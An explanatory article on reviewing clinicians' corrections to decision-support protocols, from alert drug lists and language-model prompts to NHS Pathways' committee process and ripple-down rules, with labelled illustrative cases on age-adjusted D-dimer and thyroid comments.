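# Reviewing Clinicians' Corrections to AI-Assisted Diagnostic Protocols and Keeping the Protocols Current

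## What a diagnostic protocol is and what it means to correct one

A diagnostic protocol is a written or computable set of steps, criteria and cut-offs for reaching a diagnosis or ruling one out. One example is Wells' criteria for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The doctor adds up points for findings such as a heart rate above 100, recent surgery or coughing blood. In the common two-level version, patients who score above 4 get a scan, and a blood test can rule out a clot in those who score lower. Hospitals now run many protocols through clinical decision support, software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. Richardson, Dauber-Decker and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers to the Use of Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 12 emergency clinicians about what kept them from using one such tool, which applies Wells' criteria before imaging.

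The software draws its advice from a knowledge base of stored rules, value lists and guidance. Some of the advice is wrong, because people make mistakes when they build the knowledge base and because medical knowledge changes afterwards. The clinicians who receive the advice are often the first to notice. A correction is a clinician's report that the advice was wrong, with or without a proposed change to the protocol. Reviewing corrections means working out which reports are right, what to change in response, and who has the authority to change it.

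A correction can be very small. Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt University Medical Center both let staff comment on the alerts that appear in the patient record, and *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes what the two organisations did with the comments. One of them had an alert meant to warn anaesthetists when a patient due for coronary bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, in the previous 24 hours. A clinician dismissed the alert and typed that the patient had "already received beta blocker". Reviewers opened the chart and found that the patient had received two doses of carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's list, in the previous day. The team added carvedilol to the list and the alert appeared 97% less often, so presumably almost every earlier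 warning had been false.

(Strictly, this alert concerned a treatment and not a diagnosis. The machinery is the same, since a diagnostic rule also compares the patient's record with stored lists and cut-offs.)

Carvedilol drops off such lists because some drug vocabularies allow each drug only one class, as Wright, Wright and colleagues (2018) explain in *Smashing the strict hierarchy*. Carvedilol blocks both alpha and beta receptors, so it may be classed separately as an "alpha/beta blocker", and a rule that looks up "beta blockers" then misses it. Wright and colleagues collected three earlier reports of the same fault. In one, doctors had started a heart-attack patient on carvedilol in hospital. At discharge, a false alert led a junior doctor to prescribe atenolol, a second beta blocker, and the patient returned to the emergency department with a slow heartbeat and low blood pressure. Many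 other drugs also belong to more than one class, including 24% of those in use at one large hospital group under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classification.

### What a correction changes inside the software

The bypass alert is decision support that runs on fixed rules. It shows a warning if the patient is due for surgery and no drug on the list appears in the last 24 hours of the record. People write the conditions in such systems and can rewrite them, so correcting one means editing a rule, a cut-off or a value list. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, introduced a similar system in 2019 and 2020, with decision trees inside the patient record that covered only some common conditions. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of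 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality work at the same time. Rules like these also have to be kept up to date. The 2026 review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* found that getting revised guidelines into the software in time was among the barriers that studies in cancer surgery reported most often.

A statistical model offers no such line to edit. It computes a risk from the patient's data, using numerical weights that a fitting procedure chose to match past cases. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, the formula is

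risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)),

where each x is a finding, such as a temperature or a laboratory value, and each w is a weight. Suppose a doctor sees that the model gave a low risk to a patient who turned out to be gravely ill. Nobody can sensibly write "except for patients like this one" into the formula. The developer can relabel the case if its label was wrong, add more cases like it, or add a variable that the model lacked, and then fit the model again. Refitting can move all the weights, and with them the risks of patients for whom the old model was right. (The hospital can also move the cut-off at which a risk sets off an alert. That is really a rule edit, and it leaves the weights alone.) Clinicians may not even have a way to send in the correction: when Rubins and colleagues wrote, neither of their organisations had an equivalent feedback tool for predictive models.

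Correcting a protocol that runs on a language model usually means changing the text that people give the model. Penda has corrected its current tool, AI Consult, this way, without retraining the model. When a clinician finishes typing in a field such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to a general-purpose model, which was GPT-4o in the 2025 study. It also sends a prompt containing a summary of the relevant guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics, and worked examples of green, yellow and red answers. A red answer produces a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. Early on, red alerts appeared far too often for gaps in the patient's recorded history, so Penda made the threshold more lenient, mostly by rewording instructions and choosing examples. Later, comments from clinicians helped the team stop the tool from requesting tests that the clinics could not perform.

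Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had AI Consult. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 randomised trial of the same tool by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, found it safe but detected no significant reduction in treatment failure within 14 days. An expert panel in that trial read 1,000 outputs behind red alerts and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. It rated 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so some outputs still need correction.

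Other systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software selects documents when a user asks a question and supplies them to the language model with the question. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant at a European university hospital that draws on the patient's record, internal and regional clinical documents, and the medical literature. Correcting such a system might mean replacing a superseded protocol in the document collection or fixing the search so that it finds the right page. The 2026 review *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends that developers check version control, and performance after guideline updates, before putting such a system into live use. Some systems combine retrieval with further training. The diabetes model in *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using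 Large Language Models* was further trained on hospital records and also retrieves treatment guidelines and clinical protocols. Bad advice from this model could come from its weights or from the retrieved documents, and whoever corrects it has to find out which.

### Four things a clinician may mean by "this is wrong"

The carvedilol alert had a build fault, meaning that the software did not do what its designers intended. Nobody disputed the medicine. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found such malfunctions to be frequent and traced them to recurring causes such as updated code sets, system upgrades and moves between computing environments. To correct a build fault, someone compares what the software does with what its designers intended, repairs the difference and tests the repair. Testing matters because a repair can easily make a drug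 list too broad. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes several organisations whose lists of beta blockers included timolol eye drops, a glaucoma treatment, so the alert did not appear for heart patients who used the eye drops but took no other beta blocker. Fixing the carvedilol list by adding every drug with any beta-blocking ingredient would create the same fault, and clinicians rarely complain when an alert fails to appear.

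Software can also work exactly as designed but follow outdated guidance. JAMA Performance Improvement (2018), a medical podcast, reviewed a case in which a hospital had built a guideline into an order set, a ready-made bundle of orders for a given condition. The hospital did not update the order set when the guideline changed, and a patient who had just had a heart attack received beta blockers when they were contraindicated. An engineer who checked the order set against its original specification would have found nothing wrong. Correcting it requires someone who can read the newer evidence, decide what the protocol should now be, and find where the old version is still in use. AHRQ PSNet's *From guideline to order set to patient harm* (2018) summarises an editorial on the case, which proposes a process for keeping order sets and decision support current.

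A rule can become outdated when local practice changes, as well as when new evidence appears. At Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the organisation ended universal masking for COVID-19. (An override is a clinician's decision not to follow the software's advice, often with a typed reason.) *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a technical group found no error in the alert's logic and no change to its build. The end of masking was only part of the explanation, since bedside nurses also felt that infection control staff should handle the alert. The team recommended showing it only to those staff. This kind of decline in accuracy, as patients, practice or data change, is called drift.

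Even a sound protocol does not fit some patients. One comment that Rubins and colleagues sampled reads "Low BPs within normal limits for her". The cut-off for low blood pressure may be right in general, and this woman may still be healthy below it. The right response is to treat her differently, record why, and leave the cut-off unchanged, because lowering it to suit her would hide dangerous readings in other people. *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* lists other good reasons to override an alert, including that the patient already tolerates the drug or that no good alternative exists. But an exception that keeps recurring should be reviewed. One alert in the study by Rubins and colleagues prompted doctors to restore a patient's missing "primary team". It fired for every patient at a small community hospital because that hospital did not assign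 primary teams. The informatics staff talked to the hospital's leadership and switched the alert off there.

Complaints are hardest to resolve when competent doctors disagree with each other. *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines* describes software for opioid treatment of chronic pain. The developers asked the guideline's authors to check the coded rules, and they accepted many and rejected others. For example, they objected to excluding every patient with a cancer diagnosis, because people with cancer can have chronic pain from some other cause. That dispute is about coding, and better wording can settle it. But the guideline's authors also disagreed among themselves over whether the software should firmly advise stopping opioids. Chart review and debugging can't resolve that disagreement. Either someone with recognised authority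 has to choose, or the software has to present the question as open.

Reviewers can seldom tell from a typed complaint which of these problems caused it, and sometimes the advice was not wrong. When one of the two organisations switched on a set of alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, clinicians kept objecting that their patients were not septic. The informatics team concluded that the main problem was the display, which did not show why the alert had fired. They added the risk factors, vital signs and laboratory values behind each alert, rather than rewriting the diagnostic criteria as the comments seemed to call for. The alerts fired as often as before, and clinicians seemed happier with them.

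### One patient, or every later patient

The clinician who dismissed the bypass alert had already dealt with that patient, but the next carvedilol patient's doctor would see the same false warning until someone edited the list. The same is true of a language model system. A doctor who tells the model mid-conversation that it is mistaken may get better advice for that patient, but other doctors will keep getting the old advice until someone changes the instructions, the documents or the weights.

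A mistaken edit affects every patient who meets the rule's conditions, through doctors who don't know the rule has changed, whereas a mistaken override affects one patient, whose doctor can reconsider. Rubins and colleagues describe a team that was preparing an information sheet about an alert for a group of antidepressants that can interact with anaesthetic drugs. To get a screenshot easily, the team set the alert to fire for every adult, and the setting accidentally went into the live system. Staff fixed it within four hours, but by then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with an average of 1.5 a day since. The repair was quick because clinicians complained within minutes. They get no such prompt when an edit silences a warning they need. Leaving a known fault in place also affects every patient the rule covers, as it did the patient who went home on two beta blockers.

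People disagree about who may change a protocol. Some want a review committee of clinical and technical experts to decide on each change before it affects any advice. Others would let the expert responsible for the protocol correct it directly, arguing that this person knows the medicine and can act the same day. Still others would let a developer make the kinds of change that a regulator has authorised beforehand, as in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer then needs no new marketing application for each change that the plan covers. Working systems combine these arrangements. In the cases above, an enterprise-wide committee had set the criteria for sepsis, while the report of the missing carvedilol went to the informatics team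 that read the comments.

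## The case for committee review before any change

People who want a committee to approve every change argue mainly that one shared protocol reaches many patients. NHS Pathways, for example, is the triage software behind England's 111 urgent-care line and more than half of its 999 ambulance lines. A health advisor, usually without clinical qualifications, asks questions that rule out the most dangerous explanations first, and the answers lead to an outcome such as an ambulance or a GP appointment, not a diagnosis. NHS England (2026) told a coroner in March that the system supports over 2.5 million assessments a month. At that volume, an edit that gave the wrong outcome to one caller in a thousand would misdirect about 2,500 people a month.

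Changing a single question can also affect many pathways. One question asks about a rash that doesn't fade under pressure, a sign of meningococcal septicaemia (blood poisoning by the bacteria that also cause meningitis). NHS England (2026) told a Surrey coroner in July that this question, for patients too ill to carry on normal activities, appears in over 100 pathways. The coroner had asked why the software had no sepsis pathway, and NHS England explained that callers report symptoms, so the check has to be in every pathway where sepsis might be the cause. A clinician who wants to reword the question after one bad call is probably thinking of one pathway, but whoever makes the edit will either change all of them at once or have to find every copy.

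A single clinician will also struggle to notice when a change has gone wrong, because the harm is usually rare. Suppose an edit makes a protocol miss one dangerous case in every hundred patients it clears. A doctor who clears 50 patients a year with it has about a 60% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of having no misses that year, and will reasonably conclude that the edit works. Even if there is a miss, the patient may well go to another hospital. A group that can pull the records of 5,000 such patients should find about 50 misses.

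A change can also have effects far from the case that prompted it. Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group now called Mass General Brigham, kept a list of codes for total hysterectomy that left out partial hysterectomies. Its software used the list to switch off reminders for cervical smears, and a woman who has had a partial hysterectomy usually still has her cervix. A doctor who noticed the missing codes but didn't know how the list was used might think they had been left out by mistake. Partners required a subject expert to approve such lists before release.

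Some side effects of a change fall on other callers, and the doctor who suggests the change has no way of seeing them. NHS Pathways counted about 2.04 million triaged calls in June 2025, with a median of 330 seconds from the start of triage to the end of the advice. A new ten-second question for every caller would take up roughly 5,700 hours of advisors' time a month, and other callers would wait longer for an answer.

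Hospital committees make a similar complaint about pop-up alerts. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, seven of whom help run the alerts. One committee member said that only a very large safety issue or a regulatory demand would now justify another alert, "because we have too many of them". Everyone who asks for an alert has a decent reason for that one, so somebody has to look at the total number.

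Because a protocol affects many patients, delay can also do widespread harm when the fault is already in the protocol. A committee can limit that harm by treating dangerous faults as emergencies and letting the rest wait, as NHS Pathways tries to do.

### Who sits on the committee

According to NHS Pathways' account of how it handles clinical enquiries, its own clinicians discuss every report, with at least two doctors and two registered nurses or paramedics present. They can escalate a report to the National Clinical Assurance Group, senior clinicians from outside the team who oversee the safety of the outcomes that callers reach. The outside group therefore doesn't approve every edit. Presumably the in-house clinicians settle most of them and escalate the broad or difficult ones.

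The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges hosts the independent group, as NHS England (2026) confirmed to a London coroner in August. Older accounts give another name and host. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *NHS pathways national clinical governance group* dates from when that college was the host, and lists changes to stroke identification and a shorter time to CPR among those the group had supported. The Academy had the role by January 2025, when the health minister Karin Smyth (2025) described the oversight in *Health Services*, a written answer to Parliament. (In its June 2026 release note, NHS Pathways (2026) calls the body the National Clinical Advisory Group, probably by mistake.)

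The group's membership list, on a page last edited in June 2024, has 17 entries. They include general practice, emergency medicine, paediatrics, obstetrics, psychiatry, nursing, pharmacists, dentists and the medical directors of ambulance services. If a surgeon proposes an amendment, these members can explain how it would affect a feverish child or the supply of ambulances. But the list includes no patients and nobody from laboratory medicine or radiology, so reviewing a change that involves a blood test depends on the members knowing whom to ask. The commissioner of the software also has a seat, and presumably cares about demand on services as well as safety.

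American hospitals mostly run their committees in-house. In 2011 researchers published case studies of how five US health organisations governed decision support, after visiting three of them and sending questionnaires to all five. The organisations ranged from academic hospitals to small practices, and some had built their own software. The researchers recommended six practices for governance and four for managing the stored content. *Recommended practices for computerized clinical decision support and knowledge management* (Ash, Sittig and colleagues, 2012) covers the same topics at two community hospitals and five clinic organisations, which tend to have fewer informatics staff.

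A few commercial record systems now dominate American hospitals, which has narrowed what a committee can decide. A governance member at Brigham told Khan and Schnipper that a pop-up is sometimes the only tool available, because the hospital can't alter the part of the system that needs changing. Specialty committees there, such as those for nursing and medication safety, decide on requests for new alerts. Clinical leads, who are practising doctors, review requests from their own hospital and help the information systems staff with the design.

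Two pharmacists and two nurses from the committee gave interviews, but the alerts interrupt the doctors and other clinicians who write orders. A member of the information systems staff thought an alert was doing really well if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time, while the clinicians complained of false alarms. These few interviews at one hospital may not be typical, but they are a reason to give the people who receive the advice a seat on the committee.

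Committees also need rules about members' interests, because somebody may profit from the advice. The US health records company Practice Fusion agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, after it took money from an opioid maker and let that maker influence an alert about treating pain. The US Institute of Medicine advised in 2011 that the chair of a guideline panel should have no conflict of interest and that members with conflicts should be a minority. A protocol committee can adopt the same rules and ask anyone with a financial stake to leave the room for the vote. Some conflicts involve no outside money. A department short of scanner time gains from a rule that sends it fewer patients, and the person who wrote a rule is a poor judge of complaints about it.

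Dissent is harder to organise. One Brigham committee member described arguing with colleagues from patient safety, in debates that tend to favour the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". This is understandable, because a committee will hear about a death that followed a missing alert, but nobody files an incident report about yet another unnecessary one. When members can't agree, the chair can take a vote and record the minority's reasons with the decision, so that a later committee knows what evidence would justify reopening it. NHS Pathways has a procedure for disagreements about how urgent a report is. If its team would grade a report differently from the service that sent it, the team tells the service and the two agree on a grade.

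### From a report to a released change

To act on a report, reviewers need to know the patient's findings, the software's advice, and what the clinician thinks the advice should have been. Services that use NHS Pathways enter their reports in a log that all of them can read, leaving out details that could identify the patient. The log includes near misses and suggestions as well as serious incidents and referrals to a coroner, according to NHS Pathways' *Clinical safety and governance*. Hospitals can be less well equipped. A clinical lead at Brigham said that users had only the comment section, which was mostly "very angry".

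People often propose a solution without stating the problem. A Brigham clinical lead explained that the person who requested an alert is not there when the reviewers discuss it, so the reviewers have to work out what it was for. Australian health staff quoted in *Evaluation of a clinical decision support design guideline* (2026) wanted a compulsory checklist for every request. One objected to requests that amount to "build this alert" and preferred to start with what had gone wrong, since the solution might be another kind of support.

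Next comes the grading. NHS Pathways reserves Priority 1 for an actual or possible case that meets three conditions:

- there is a high clinical risk of death, permanent harm or serious reversible harm;
- the software may be a root cause;
- the risk needs a solution or workaround within 24 hours.

Priority 2 covers the same harms where a change to the software could reduce the risk, without the 24-hour condition. Most other entries are change requests, questions and feedback. The service that reports the problem proposes the grade, which is sensible because it knows what happened to the patient. It may not know whether the software was at fault, so the NHS Pathways team checks.

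The reviewers then reconstruct the case. In a hospital they open the chart, which is how the informatics team in the earlier example discovered that the bypass patient had received carvedilol. NHS Pathways analyses its triage data and any available data on what happened to callers afterwards. If the problem looks real, a staff librarian searches for evidence, and the team can consult outside specialists or the relevant royal college. For some content, the outside opinion serves as a second check. NHS England told the coroner in March that Resuscitation Council UK had approved all the instructions on resuscitation.

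The committee should give reasons for its decision, especially when it refuses a change. One refusal by the NHS Pathways team is on public record. A patient who had recently had neurosurgery died in February 2025, some weeks after a triage call that ended in a referral to speak to a clinician within two hours. The London Ambulance Service recommended adding neurosurgery to the on-screen notes for the head injury and vomiting pathways. The NHS Pathways team formally received the case on 30 July 2026, 17 months after the death, and reviewed it the next day. It declined to make the change. NHS England explained to the coroner that the software works from symptoms, that nobody could add a question for every possible operation, and that callers with instructions from a hospital already have their own route. The relevant pathways also ask about any operation in the last seven days.

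These reasons are open to challenge. A patient eight days after surgery would answer no to that last question, and NHS England acknowledged that some calls reach an outcome before the question comes up. The team also agreed to re-examine the training for the hospital-instructions route, in case callers don't mention their surgery or don't realise it matters. Because NHS England put its reasoning in writing, the ambulance service can answer it point by point, and other services can read the team's reasons in the log before making the same request.

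Once the reviewers accept a change, someone builds it and other people test it. NHS Pathways checks the logic, proofreads the wording, has clinicians check the content, and runs test scenarios. Regression testing also belongs at this stage, with stored cases re-run after the change to see whether advice that was right has become wrong. Brigham runs new decision support in silent mode, usually for a few weeks, so that staff can see when an alert would have appeared before it interrupts anyone. The Safety Critical Systems Club notes that in England two NHS standards require a clinical risk assessment of health software, including decision support, before anyone uses it, and that NHS England is reviewing both to take account of AI.

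NHS Pathways also releases new versions in stages. A few services, the early adopters, try the new version on live calls, and the rest follow if the trial goes well. All users have to complete training on each release. NHS Pathways' *2025 archived clinical release notes* cover five releases, which came 12 to 14 weeks apart. A routine correction that misses one release therefore waits about three months for the next, although the team can issue an urgent release for a Priority 1 fault.

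The note for the release of 29 June 2026 shows the kinds of changes this process produces. After the independent group had reviewed the limb injury pathways, NHS Pathways added a question about whether a torn-off nail came off in the last 24 hours. References to adrenaline injections now allow for a nasal spray that the UK medicines regulator has approved. Following feedback from the independent group, the software also now sends people who have already seen a doctor about a skin lump to home care if the lump isn't on the head or neck and they have no high temperature. Some of them would previously have gone back to their GP. A change like that deserves outside scrutiny more than most, because it saves the health service an appointment by having the patient take on the risk.

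The person who reported the problem should then get a reply, or they will probably stop reporting. NHS Pathways posts its responses, reasons and timescales in the log. Someone also has to review the change after it has been in use for a while. At Mayo Clinic, according to Al Wahsh and colleagues, people who propose a new alert have traditionally reported on its value within three months of its introduction, and the committee has since added dashboards for continuing checks. The South Australian service puts a feedback button on every clinical pathway and formally reviews each one every three years, according to HealthPathways SA's *Pathway Review*. At Brigham, the information systems member admitted that the hospital had "probably slacked a bit" on reviewing alerts after release.

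The last safeguard is rollback, which means restoring the previous version if the new one causes harm. It works only if someone has kept that version intact and the staff on duty have permission to restore it without waiting for the next meeting.

### An illustration: the age-adjusted D-dimer cut-off

The hospitals and people in this example are invented; the medical rule, the evidence for it and the unit problem are real. Four hospitals share a protocol for suspected pulmonary embolism, based on the two-level version of Wells' criteria. Patients who score 4 or less have a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment that the body produces when it breaks down a clot, and those with a result below 500 micrograms per litre don't need a scan. D-dimer rises with age even in people without a clot, so under the fixed cut-off many older patients have scans that find nothing.

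An emergency doctor submits the case of a 75-year-old with a Wells score of 3 and a D-dimer of 650, whose scan was clear. The doctor proposes a new rule that patients over 50 should not be scanned if their D-dimer is below ten times their age. The cut-off at 75 would be 750, so this patient would have gone home without a scan. Nobody was seriously harmed, so the committee's secretary grades the report as a routine change request.

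Two reviewers open the chart and confirm the score and the result. They also look up last year's patients over 50 whose results fell between the old cut-off and the proposed one. Suppose they find 300, all of whom had scans, and none had a clot. That is encouraging, but zero in 300 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1% (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients), so the hospitals' own records aren't enough to decide.

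The librarian finds the main trial, ADJUST-PE, which Righini and colleagues published in 2014. They followed 331 patients who were not scanned because their D-dimer, though above 500, was below the age-adjusted cut-off. One had a clot in the next three months (0.3%, 95% confidence interval 0.1% to 1.7%). With the age-adjusted cut-off, the blood test could rule out a clot in 29.7% of patients aged 75 or over without a high clinical probability of one, up from 6.4% with the fixed cut-off. In its 2019 guideline, the European Society of Cardiology says doctors should consider an age-adjusted cut-off as an alternative to the fixed one.

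A reviewer reading the trial notices that the rule excludes high-probability patients. Their risk is so high that a low D-dimer doesn't safely rule out a clot, and in ADJUST-PE they went on to imaging whatever their result. The doctor wrote "above age 50" without this exclusion, so software that applied the wording literally would also clear a 75-year-old with a Wells score of 6. The doctor surely took the exclusion for granted, as any emergency physician would, but the software will apply only the conditions written down for it.

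The committee has no laboratory specialist, so it consults one. Three of the hospitals' laboratories report D-dimer in fibrinogen-equivalent units, the units of the 500 cut-off. The fourth uses D-dimer units, which give a number about half as large for the same blood, so the protocol has always stored a cut-off of 250 for that laboratory. The proposed formula would overwrite both cut-offs. A 75-year-old with a result of 600 at the fourth hospital has the equivalent of 1,200 at the others and needs a scan, but the software would compare 600 with 750 and clear her. The American College of Emergency Physicians' 2018 policy sets the cut-off for tests that report in D-dimer units at five times the patient's age, which is 375 for this patient. The doctor who proposed the change works at one of the other three hospitals and has never seen a result in D-dimer units.

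One committee member advises a company that makes D-dimer tests, so she declares this and does not vote. Another would prefer a cut-off that varies with the clinical probability of a clot, which the European guideline also allows. The committee approves the age-adjusted rule with two added conditions, a Wells score of 4 or less and a formula that depends on the unit of measurement. It records its reasons and the objection.

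A programmer builds the rule so that it gives no all-clear when a result arrives without a unit. The team then runs stored cases through the old protocol, the doctor's wording and the approved version:

| Stored case | Old protocol | Doctor's wording | Approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 75, score 3, D-dimer 650 (fibrinogen-equivalent units) | Scan | No scan | No scan |
| Age 75, score 3, D-dimer 600 (D-dimer units) | Scan | No scan | Scan |
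| Age 75, score 6, D-dimer 650 (fibrinogen-equivalent units) | Scan | No scan | Scan |
| Age 45, score 2, D-dimer 480 (fibrinogen-equivalent units) | No scan | No scan | No scan |

The 45-year-old is included in case someone later drops the age limit from the formula. That patient's cut-off would then fall to 450, and younger patients would get scans they don't need.

After three weeks in silent mode, the rule goes live in two emergency departments. The team makes sure one of them is at the fourth hospital. If the team had tried the doctor's original wording only at the other three, it would have missed the unit fault. The doctor gets a reply that explains both added conditions.

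The committee schedules a review six months later to count the patients who went home without a scan under the new rule and came back with a clot within three months. It also decides in advance what would trigger a rollback, such as a single all-clear based on the wrong unit. Restoring the old rule would protect future patients, but someone would still have to call those already sent home under the new one. The software therefore has to record which version of the protocol was used for each patient.

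## The case for letting the responsible expert correct the system directly

A committee spends much of its time working out how a proposed change would affect other patients. Paul Compton, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), the pathologist Glenn Edwards and their colleagues thought software could do a good part of this work. If so, when the doctor signing a laboratory report saw that the computer's comment was wrong, they could fix the rule immediately.

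They came to this view through trouble with an older program. GARVAN-ES1, one of the first medical expert systems in routine use, added clinical comments to blood test reports at the Garvan Institute in Sydney from 1984 (Richards, 2009, *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*). Developers at the time expected a specialist, the "knowledge engineer", to interview an expert at length and turn the answers into a complete set of rules. By the time GARVAN-ES1 had grown to about 650 rules for sixty diagnoses, its maintainers could add only about two rules a day.

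Compton noticed that the experts' explanations kept changing. Kang, Preston and Compton argue in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that experts justify their judgements and never really report how they reached them. The justification depends on the alternative they are arguing against. A pathologist who has to explain why a patient doesn't have an overactive thyroid will mention whatever sets this patient apart from people who do. The same pathologist may never mention that feature in an interview, because nothing there calls it to mind.

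If that is right, the best time to ask an expert for a rule is just after the software has given a wrong answer, and the rule should apply only in the circumstances where the expert gave it. "Never" is too strong, since doctors did write down Wells' criteria. But the missing exclusion in the emergency doctor's D-dimer proposal is the sort of omission Compton had in mind.

### How ripple-down rules work

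The group called its method ripple-down rules. Each rule has conditions and a comment, and the rules form a tree. The software tests the top-level rules against the patient's data. When a rule's conditions hold, the software then tests the exceptions attached to that rule, and the exceptions to those. The last rule that holds on each path supplies a comment for the report.

A correction goes like this:

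1. The expert states what the comment should have been for the patient on the screen.
2. The software attaches a new rule beneath the rule that gave the wrong comment. (If a comment was simply missing, the new rule goes in at the top level. If a comment should disappear, the new rule is a "stopping rule" that has no comment.)
3. The expert chooses conditions that are true of this patient and justify the change.
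4. The software finds the cornerstone cases, the stored patients for whom people wrote earlier rules, that reach the same place in the tree. It displays any that also meet the new conditions. For each one the expert either accepts the new comment or adds a condition that excludes that patient.
5. Once no conflicts remain, the rule takes effect and the new patient becomes a cornerstone case too.

Sometimes no single feature separates the new patient from all the cornerstones, since one may differ in age and another in medication. Kang and colleagues therefore have the software show the expert one conflicting case at a time. After the expert adds a condition, the software drops every case that the condition excludes. The expert usually needs only a few conditions.

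A new rule can change the advice only for patients who meet both its own conditions and those on the path down to the faulty rule. Everyone else gets the same advice as before, including kinds of patients not found in the stored cases or seen anywhere yet. This guarantee is weakest for a rule added at the top level, where there are no path conditions and the new rule applies to anyone who meets its own.

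According to Richards, nobody edits or deletes rules in the purer versions, and experts only add exceptions. UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules* explains that the aim is to keep changes from damaging what the system could already do and from getting harder to make as the system grows.

### Two corrections to a thyroid report

This example uses invented patients and rules. TSH is the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and it falls when the blood contains too much thyroid hormone. A laboratory starts with one rule, which adds "Suggests an overactive thyroid" if TSH is below 0.4 milliunits per litre. The rule's cornerstone case is Ms A, who has a TSH of 0.05 and takes no medicines.

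A report then arrives for Mr B, whose TSH is 0.2. His notes list thyroxine, a replacement thyroid hormone, so the tablets are the more likely cause. The pathologist changes the comment to "Thyroxine dose may be too high" and gives his low TSH as the reason. Ms A's TSH is also low, so the software displays her case as a conflict, because the rule would attribute her result to tablets she doesn't take. The pathologist adds the condition "notes mention thyroxine", her case no longer conflicts, and the new rule goes in beneath the old one.

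Some weeks later the software gives the same comment for Ms C, who takes thyroxine because surgeons removed her thyroid to treat cancer. After some thyroid cancers, doctors keep TSH low on purpose, since TSH can stimulate any remaining cancer cells. A GP who acted on the comment might cut a dose that a specialist had chosen for this reason. The pathologist writes a better comment, with the condition "notes mention thyroid cancer".

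This time the software displays Ms D. A colleague had stored her case with a separate rule about her raised thyroid antibodies. She has a low TSH, takes thyroxine, and her notes read "family history of thyroid cancer". The pathologist hadn't thought of that. She adds a condition to exclude it, and the laboratory now has three rules:

| Rule | Attached beneath | Conditions | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
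| 1 | Nothing (top level) | TSH below 0.4 | Suggests an overactive thyroid |
| 2 | Rule 1 | Notes mention thyroxine | Thyroxine dose may be too high |
| 3 | Rule 2 | Notes mention thyroid cancer, but no family history of it | Low TSH may be intended after thyroid cancer; check the target before changing the dose |

A cancer patient with a high TSH never reaches rule 3, because rule 1 doesn't hold. A patient who has had thyroid cancer and also has a family history of it will still get the wrong comment until somebody notices and adds a fourth rule. If the laboratory hadn't happened to store Ms D's case, rule 3 would have been added without its second condition, and the pathologist would have had no warning.

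The method would have automatically prevented one of the D-dimer proposal's two faults. The software would have attached the age-adjusted rule beneath the rule that sends low-scoring patients for a scan, so a patient with a Wells score of 6 could never have reached the new rule. The method would probably have missed the confusion over units, unless the stored cases happened to include a suitable older patient from the fourth hospital.

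The cornerstone check also accepts any condition that separates the cases, whether or not it has anything to do with the disease. Kang and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the human with simulated experts of varying skill, on three data sets, one of them from GARVAN-ES1. Simulated experts with some knowledge of which conditions mattered built systems about as accurate as a machine-learning program did. The one that picked distinguishing conditions at random was the exception. So the software can hold a competent expert to consistency, but it can't supply the competence. (The simulated experts had also learned from the whole data set, test cases included, so the study reveals little about experts who are themselves mistaken.)

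### The record in laboratories

PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, was the first system to use the method every day. It went into routine use with about 200 rules. In 1993 its developers reported that it had over 950 after nine months, covering thyroid function, arterial blood gases and some other groups of tests. One staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of ordinary duties, without any programming. The system later reached about 1,800 rules, and the hospital had needed a programmer only to set up the data at the start.

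PEIRS could give only one conclusion per report. Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992), in *Ripple down rules*, acknowledged that they had to treat a patient with two diseases as having a single composite disease, and that an expert might have to enter the same knowledge in more than one place. The later version follows every path at once, which removed the need for composite diseases. Some repetition remains because two overlapping rules can give the same wrong comment, and each then needs its own exception. Richards reports that commercial versions can add the extra exceptions automatically, and that an expert usually reaches a precise enough rule after two or three cases.

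*Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Edwards and two colleagues, 2006) is the fullest account of the method in use. Over 29 months, the pathologists at one laboratory added 16,558 rules, while the software interpreted about 6.3 million cases. Each rule took an average of about 77 seconds to add, for a total of roughly 350 hours, or 12 hours a month. Pathologists edited fewer than 1.5% of the reports, and within five months the laboratory was releasing over 80% of them without anyone reading them first. Correcting the system this way is much faster than waiting for an NHS Pathways release.

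The authors had a financial interest in Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the software. This is no reason to doubt the counts of rules and cases, because the software logs them, but it is a reason to look carefully at the paper's criteria for success.

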